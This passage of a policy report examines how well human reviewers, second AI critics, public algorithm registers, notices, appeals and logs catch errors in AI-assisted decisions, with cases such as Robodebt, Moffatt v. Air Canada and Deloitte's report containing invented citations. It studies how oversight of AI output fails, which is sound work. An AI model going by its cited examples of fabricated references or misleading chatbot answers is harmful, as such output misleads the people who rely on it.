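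A better AI may also make errors that are harder to see. The video experts in *EduPanel* caught 55% of planted errors of four points on the rating scale, but only 29% of two-point errors. If improvements to the AI mainly remove large errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors even if they stay just as alert.

Checking less can also be sensible when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used an AI model to review AI-written drafts about company accounts. The researchers told the reviewer to count each look-up in the accounts as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the researchers told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. A clerk who skims because she knows the AI is nearly always right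 may be making the same calculation.

The catch rate therefore probably falls as the AI improves, but nobody knows by how much for caseworkers who review a language model's output. To measure this, an experiment would have to give similar staff similar cases with error rates of, say, 10%, 2% and 0.5%, and none of these studies did that.

### Evidence from agencies and clinics

Field studies seldom measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because someone would have to re-examine the cases to count all the errors. They do show that reviewers catch some errors and miss others.

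Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff used an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The staff overrode many of its errors. He also cites London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many sent them without a proper review because their managers set targets for the number of notices. Laboratory tests of how many errors reviewers catch, run without such targets, would not have predicted this.

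*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot was usually right, notes by doctors who relied on it could look much like notes by doctors who didn't. The result therefore does not show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

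### Time, information and the freedom to disagree

Agencies can change the conditions in which reviewers work. In *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on welfare staff, Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected these conditions. She studied the Polish employment offices mentioned earlier and found that four kinds of factors shape oversight: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

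Time is the simplest condition. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out that agencies usually adopt AI to process more cases with the same staff, which leaves little time for review unless the agency budgets for it. They want dedicated staff with time and support to analyse and overturn the AI's decisions. The EDPS adds that the time needed depends on the judgment involved. A reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photo shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows an offence.

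More time helps little if the reviewer has nothing to compare the AI's output with. *Counting the Bandages* measured this for its AI reviewer, using 25 faulty drafts at each setting:

| Look-ups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer caught nothing without access to the accounts, because a wrong number in a well-written draft looks like a correct one. A clerk who sees only the chatbot's letter to the grieving passenger has the same problem. She also needs the booking record and the policy page, preferably on the same screen, since people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

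Reviewers also need authority to override the system, and a formal right to do so is not enough. In Poland, the managers who discouraged overrides feared scrutiny from above. The EDPS notes that a reviewer may hesitate to override the system because she will be in trouble if it turns out to have been right. If she approves a wrong output, she can put part of the blame on the system. Some US agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than overriding it. An agency could also ask for reasons in a sample of approvals.

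Even reviewers who feel free to disagree with an AI may not do so in the way the rules intend. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. An agency that wants its reviewers to correct bias has to make correcting bias a goal of the organisation.

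Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban are more hopeful about oversight than these findings support. They write that oversight improves outcomes and makes harm less likely, and they cite Green's article in support, although Green argues that people usually can't provide that protection. But they concede that research does not yet show which kinds of oversight or training work in public benefits programs, and they advise agencies to monitor their own results.

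### Deciding before seeing the AI's output

A reviewer who makes a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Green considers this one of the more promising remedies and cites experiments in which it improved the joint results of reviewer and AI.

The video experts in *EduPanel* gave their own ratings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. Where the AI was wrong, they revised 21% of 312 ratings, and 17% of those revisions were misdirected. That is about 11 ratings, or 3.5% of the 312, so wrong AI ratings did little damage. The study had no group that saw the AI's rating before forming an opinion, so it can't show how much the order helped.

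The drawback is that the reviewer does all the work of deciding, so the AI saves no time on that case. At the airline, this makes sense for the few doubtful claims that reach a clerk, but not for every reply.

A lighter version interrupts the reviewer with questions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants were better at judging the AI's advice when the AI asked them questions about the decision or showed its confidence, but they still tended to follow wrong advice. Tests of these prompts should include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does. Otherwise, a prompt that makes people suspicious of everything would look like a success.

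### Planted errors

An office can mix known errors into the reviewers' work so that errors seem less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise calls the tendency to miss rare targets stubborn.

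The increase in false alarms could cancel the gain. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 10 real errors and the office adds 40 planted ones, so that nearly 5% of the outputs reviewers see are wrong. If their catch rate on real errors doubles from 30% to 60%, they catch three more. But if they also wrongly change 1.3% of correct outputs instead of 1%, they add about three errors, and the 40 extra reviews leave the total number of errors about the same.

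Planted errors are still useful for measuring the catch rate, because no one has to re-examine real cases. If reviewers catch 44 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 34% and 54%. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the AI really makes, and the software has to remove them before any letter goes out.

### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether an AI's explanations help reviewers see where it went wrong. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the explanations may not have been the cause.

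Explanations can do harm when the AI's output is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong labels, while highlighting the relevant passages made no notable difference. The EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

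Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that may account for the differences. According to the analysis, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone, and when people have a reason to check. For the airline's clerk, a link to the policy sentence that requires an application before the flight would meet the first condition, but a fluent paragraph about why the refund is fair would not.

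### A second AI as critic

A second AI does not become less thorough when errors are rare. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. Groundedness checks are also weak at catching omissions.

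Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling several systems would increase them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them for an AI that checks published AI papers. People confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers, a precision of 83.2%. The AI also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted. Less than one false alarm per paper seems tolerable for an editor, but an office that reviews thousands of short letters a day would need to know the rate per letter.

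These catch rates are higher than most in the table of human reviewers, but the tasks differ, and a person still has to act on the critic's reports. Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-benefit reviews assumed that staff correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, a far higher share than the radiologists or video experts caught. A flag that names the problem should make correction easier, so 80% could be realistic. When he lowered the assumed rate to 60%, reviewing only the AI's flags brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, compared with 21 if staff corrected every flagged error. He did not test rates as low as those in the experiments with radiologists and tutors.

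### Rotation and divided work

Offices could also rotate reviewers between tasks or limit how long they review. No one seems to have measured how this affects people who check AI output. The drop in refusals over a long coding session suggests that shorter sessions might help. But rotation would probably help with tiredness and do little about reviewers' low expectation of finding errors, because errors are just as rare at the start of a session.

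Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though again this does not prove that the division was the reason. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* suggests a possible explanation. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its suggestions, but the researchers did not find this overreliance when people answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answer to the whole question. The airline could ask its clerk only whether the woman's phone call before the flight should count as an application, and let software apply the rest of the policy.

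## Public records, appeals and liability for errors

If the automated checks and the reviewer all miss an error, someone outside the organisation has to find it. That is usually the person affected, but it can also be a lawyer, a journalist or a researcher. What they can find out depends on the records they can get: the provider's documentation of its model, public registers of the systems agencies use, notices to the people affected, and the log of each case.

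### What providers publish about their models

Amazon publishes AI Service Cards and Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes. Both describe what a service is for, where it works badly and what deployers should test themselves. Each company chooses which test results to include. A deployer can check some of the claims with its own tests, but it has to trust the provider about training data and internal tests.

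In a dispute, such documentation is useful mainly as evidence of the provider's warnings. Microsoft tells customers that its groundedness check supports only English, so a benefits office that used it on letters in Turkish would struggle to blame Microsoft for errors the check missed. But providers can also omit the most important information. AWS, for example, gives no miss rate for its groundedness check.

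The documents describe a product in general, so the grieving passenger can't learn from them which version the airline used or with what settings. A register entry could link the documents to the airline's system, but the common templates don't include such a link. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) found in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that neither the Dutch register's standard nor the one that several European cities share has a field for a model card, which is a short description of a model's purpose, tests and limits.

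### Public registers

A public register describes the systems that agencies use, one entry per system. The table compares three national schemes.

| | UK transparency records | Canadian impact assessments | Dutch Algorithm Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entry | The public body that uses the tool | The federal department that uses the system | The public body that uses the algorithm |
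| What it contains | A short summary for the public and a longer part on operation and impact | Answers to 106 questions, a score and an impact level | Purpose, responsible use, technical functioning and status |
| What it covers | Tools of central departments and some related bodies; others may join | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Algorithms of national and local government, including simple decision rules |
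| Who checks it | No regulator | The department's privacy officials before publication; the Treasury Board oversees compliance | No mandatory independent check |

British public bodies declare the information themselves, and no regulator reviews it, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). In China, registration works as an approval that companies need before release. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets British bodies withhold details that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Withholding such details is reasonable for a fraud detector, but a person it has wrongly flagged would want them.

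The UK had published 125 records by spring 2026. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments, as well as any tools the departments had failed to identify.

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from sources that cover 72 countries. British bodies had filled in nearly every field of their 133 records, but Das and Guha could match only six of those systems to entries in a European repository with 135 British entries. The repository may use different names or include more pilot projects, so a missing match doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. Still, a register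 can have complete records without listing every system.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials analysed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a questionable measure of success, because a well-written record could increase trust in a tool without helping anyone find the tool's errors.

### How Canada scores a system

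Canada's impact assessment is published, and its score also determines what safeguards a department must provide. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a share of 169, puts the system in one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

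Suppose a benefits system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III, high impact. With 61 of the 77 points for safeguards, it stays at Level III because it is just short of the 80% needed to lower the risk score. With 62 points, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the system moves down to Level II. A single point on the department's self-assessment can therefore reduce how much human involvement the system needs.

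The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the safeguard questions, but on the risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score when it knows less about its system. The department must repeat the assessment before launch and update it when the system changes, which should fill some of the gaps in its knowledge.

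Even so, outsiders do use the published assessments. For a report carried on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, the World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how algorithms affect decisions about his clients, such as whether they may work. A lawyer with many clients can connect an assessment with a pattern of refusals, which a single applicant could hardly do.

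Canada also has a broader federal register, which lists 409 AI systems from 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that 24.4% of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Others mention only "internal documents" or something equally vague. The entries also contain little information about how officials intervene when a system misreads a complicated personal account, such as an interview or a long written explanation.

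### What the Dutch register leaves out

The Dutch government's *Algorithm Register* is larger and growing quickly. The government counted 675 entries on January 1, 2025, and Das and Guha found 1,507 in the summer of 2026. The register includes algorithms that are not AI in the usual sense, such as a decision tree that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first.

The growth partly reflects a backlog. By mid-2025, the Dutch tax service had dealt with 39 of the 84 algorithms it had identified as having a significant effect on people, according to the Dutch government. The service that pays benefits was not due to finish until 2026. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Watchdogs told Nieuwenhuizen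 the entries were of limited use to them.

Nieuwenhuizen also found a benefit in filling in the register, which its readers don't see: civil servants have to ask what the system's legal basis is and how they manage its risks. If an official then discovers that there is no legal basis, the register has prevented errors before anyone could appeal against them. The Dutch government has asked its audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries, a check that most registers lack.

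For someone who wants to challenge a decision, the most serious gap in public registers and inventories is that they rarely explain how to appeal. Of those that Das and Guha compared, only the US federal inventory has a field for this, and agencies often leave it empty.

### Notices and appeals

The deployer writes a notice to tell a person about the decision in their own case. The recipient is often the only person outside the organization who can tell whether the facts in the notice are true. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to give notice before an automated decision and to explain afterwards how and why they reached it.

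If the airline writes only "You are not eligible for the discount", the passenger doesn't know what to dispute. A better notice would state that she flew on February 26, that the airline has no earlier application from her, and that its policy requires one. It would also state that an AI system drafted the decision, and give the steps and deadline for objecting. She could then see that nobody had considered the phone call she made before the flight.

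Notices are harder to audit than registers because each goes to one person. To find out how many notices were complete, a researcher would have to collect copies from recipients or persuade the agency to release a sample.

Even when notices are good, only some people appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims and 1% of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the people it wrongly refused appeal, and 0.5% of the others do, the agency receives 50 justified appeals and 495 unjustified ones. The other 950 wrong refusals stand. If a better AI reduces the error rate to 0.1%, the agency receives about 505 appeals at the same appeal rates, of which 5 are justified.

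When 99 of 100 appellants are wrong, the officials who hear appeals may be tempted to assume that the next one is too, just as reviewers of a very accurate system may be tempted to assume that its next output is right. The appeal body therefore needs evidence about each case so that it doesn't have to rely on the system's reputation, and the AI's accuracy doesn't justify making appeals harder.

### One log entry

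That evidence comes mainly from the log. The table shows a hypothetical entry for the passenger's request and what an appeal body would lose without each field.

| Field | Entry | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 3, 2026, 14:02 | Which policy was in force |
| Her message | Flew to her father's funeral; rang the day before and got no answer; asks for the discount | Whether she mentioned the call |
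| Booking data | Flew February 26; no application on file | Whether the airline had its facts right |
| Model | Exact version, settings and instructions | Which other cases may have the same fault |
| Retrieved documents | Full text of the bereavement policy as it stood that day | Whether the model misread the policy or the policy was out of date |
| Draft | Refuses because she has already flown | Whether the model or the clerk made the error |
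| Checks | Filter: passed. Groundedness: 0.93, threshold 0.7. Logical check, rules version 6: valid | Which check failed, if any |
| Review | Clerk 27 saw the message and the draft but no phone records; approved after 40 seconds | Whether the clerk could have noticed |
| Reply | Same text as the draft, sent 14:09 | What the airline told her |

In this case, every check passed. The policy supports the refusal, which follows logically from the rules for anyone who did not apply before flying. The rules don't cover whether an unanswered call counts as an attempt to apply. The draft didn't address that question, and the clerk didn't consider it. The appeal body can ask the airline for its phone records and decide whether the call counts.

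Suppose the log contains only a link to the policy page, and the airline rewrote that page in April. The appeal body opens the link and finds a policy that doesn't match the refusal. The model may have misread the old page or followed it correctly. The airline needs to know which, because if the old page was wrong, everyone who asked that month probably got the same wrong answer.

Losing the model version does less harm to this passenger, because the appeal body can still compare her facts with the policy and correct the result. But if the fault came from an update on March 1, the airline can't identify the other customers whose requests went through the updated model. Running her message again won't show whether the update caused the error, since even the same model can answer differently on other hardware.

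Agencies can have trouble keeping old versions of a model. The 2021 edition of the Government of Canada's directive required departments with proprietary software to obtain and safeguard every released version. A provider that runs its model in its own cloud is unlikely to hand over copies. A department could at least record the version name and keep the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions.

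Public registers need a version history for the same reason. A claimant appealing a decision made in March needs the register entry as it stood then. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposal for a German register that would date every change and keep the earlier text.

The deployer usually controls the log, so outsiders can check it only if a court, regulator or ombudsman can demand it. The log also contains personal data, which is a good reason not to publish it, but this means audits of public records reveal little about whether agencies keep proper logs.

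### Robodebt: a correct calculation with the wrong rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an error can last when individual appeals succeed but nobody corrects the system. The scheme, which used fixed rules rather than AI, took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits while earning nothing appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The system treated this as hidden income and claimed money back.

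The arithmetic was right, so a more accurate computer would not have helped. The scheme lacked a check of whether the law allowed the government to calculate debts this way. Staff might have caught many of the errors by properly checking each case, but the scheme automated most of the review they had previously done by hand.

Recipients found the errors first, and some appealed. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the government neither challenged them in court nor stopped the scheme, so each successful appeal helped only one person. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in the Federal Court case *Amato v the Commonwealth*.

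The recipients paid first. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that. Taxpayers then paid for the refunds and compensation. The government had expected to save billions, but the scheme left it more than A$500 million worse off, according to the royal commission that reported in 2023.

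Peljto and colleagues point out that registers which adopt the EU AI Act's definition of AI could leave out systems that apply fixed rules to decide who is eligible for a benefit. The Dutch register's broader definition makes this omission less likely.

### Air Canada: the customer kept the evidence

The airline case at the beginning of this report has a real counterpart in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for one within 90 days of his ticket's issue date, even if he had already travelled. The same reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

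Comparing the reply with that page could have caught the contradiction. Instead, the error came to light when Moffatt applied and the airline refused. He had kept a screenshot. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay him the difference.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

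The ruling came 15 months after the chat. If Moffatt had relied on the airline's log and the airline deleted its logs after a year, the evidence might have been gone. A tribunal may believe the customer if a company can't produce its records. Because Air Canada also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, Rivers accepted the C$380 that Moffatt said an employee had quoted him by phone.

Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Apart from staff time and bad publicity, its earlier refusal to pay cost it only the interest and fees, a total of C$161.14. If a company owed the same amount to many customers, refusing them all would be cheaper than paying them all unless more than about four in five took it to a tribunal. Liability for single cases therefore gives companies little incentive to look for other customers who got the same wrong answer.

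### Deloitte: nobody looked up the references

In December 2024, Australia's employment department commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte's report came out on July 4, 2025. It found widespread problems with the system, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report also cited research papers that do not exist, and the Australian news site Region reports that it contained an invented quotation from *Amato*, the judgment that had exposed Robodebt.

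Before the report was published, someone could have searched for each reference and compared each quotation with its source. If the report had 300 references and each took three minutes to check, the work would have required 15 hours. At A$300 an hour, that would have cost A$4,500, about 1% of Deloitte's A$440,000 fee.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). He could find them because the department had published the report and outsiders can easily check references. An internal memo with the same faults might have gone unnoticed. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI.

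Deloitte agreed to return part of its fee. The amount of time the AI saved is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was worth the refund and the damage to the firm's reputation. Neither Deloitte nor the department paid for Rudge's work, so the correction looks cheaper than it was.

### Australia's missing transparency statements

Since February 2025, most Australian federal bodies have had to publish a statement about how they use AI. That November, Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 bodies for *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026). They found 101 statements but could find no statement for the other 72 bodies (42%).

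Many of the existing statements help readers little. All 101 refer to compliance with regulations, but only 41% define what the body means by AI. Half are shorter than 500 words, yet the typical statement requires university-level reading skills. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many as neither easy to find nor informative.

Officials could have found the missing statements with little technical work, by comparing their list of the bodies that had to publish with the statements online. Researchers made that comparison instead, so the public learned of the gap a year or more after the duty to publish began. Some of the 72 bodies may not use AI, and a missing statement doesn't mean that a wrong decision harmed anyone. But a person harmed by a wrong decision would have been less likely to find out that AI was involved.

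Bodies can also change a statement without leaving a public record of the change. The government's central register of these statements publishes no version history, according to ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*. The university's tracker project now records the changes itself.

### What a contract can shift

A contract between a provider and a deployer determines which of them bears a loss. It doesn't normally reduce what the deployer owes its customer, because the customer never signed it. Moffatt did not need to know who had built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it.

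Air Canada argued that its terms with the customer, the conditions of carriage, protected it. Rivers found that the airline had not proved this defence because it didn't submit the relevant part. He did not rule out that such terms could protect a deployer. Other tribunals don't have to follow his ruling, so a company that puts a clear warning next to its chatbot might do better.

Suppose the airline in the refund case wrongly refuses 1,000 customers and owes each of them $650. If the provider's software caused the error, the airline may try to recover the $650,000 from the provider. But if the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, say $60,000, the airline bears the other $590,000 even though the provider was at fault.

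If the error came from the airline's own outdated policy page, the provider would probably owe nothing, even if the contract didn't limit its liability. The parties would therefore argue about the cause, and the airline might be unable to prove its claim if the log lacks the retrieved documents. An advertised figure, such as Amazon's "up to 99%", may not help the airline much unless the contract repeats the figure and defines how to measure it.

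It is reasonable to argue that deployers should bear much of the risk, because they choose the use, write the policy and can have a person review the expensive cases. A provider with unlimited liability would also have to charge every customer for the riskiest uses. The argument is weaker for faults that deployers can't detect, such as an unannounced change to a filter. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for advance notice of changes, a right to test the system and access to the provider's records after an incident. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises departments to have lawyers look at licence terms that could restrict the departments' access to a proprietary system or their ability to test it.

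Deloitte had put its name to the work, and it paid for the errors. *Deloitte AI report* (2025) reports that the firm used OpenAI's GPT-4o through tools that the department had licensed and ran on its own cloud account. Although the department supplied the tool, it could not reasonably have taken the blame, because it was paying Deloitte to make sure that the findings and references were right.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

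Responsibility can also shift within an organisation, from the people who chose the system to the person who approved its output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Detroit investigators were in that position when their police chief blamed them for a false facial recognition match.

Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who argue that a reviewer can be responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine in practice. The log entry for the passenger's refund shows this problem, since clerk 27 approved the refusal after 40 seconds. If the log recorded only her clerk number and the word "approved", the airline could call the refusal a human error. The full entry shows that she had no phone records, so she could not have confirmed the call even if she had taken longer.

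This kind of blame becomes less fair as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a clerk reviews 10,000 drafts a year, of which 10 are wrong, and catches 4 of them. The other 6 go out with her approval, even though her work is otherwise careful. Each one looks careless to someone who examines it alone and already knows it contains an error, but the clerk had to find it among about a thousand correct drafts.

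Logs should include reviewers' names, because an appeal body may need to ask a clerk what she saw, and some reviewers do approve everything without reading it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as actual power to intervene in a system, including to change it or stop using it. By that standard, a clerk who can only approve or reject drafts is answerable for how she handles a draft, but her managers are answerable for the system and for the time and information they give her.

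An organisation can test whether the clerk or the review process failed by mixing the same case into the work of ten other clerks, with the same screen and time limit. If nine notice the error, the first clerk was probably careless. If eight miss it too, disciplining her will not prevent the next error, and the organisation should change the screen, the time limit or the decision to use the system.
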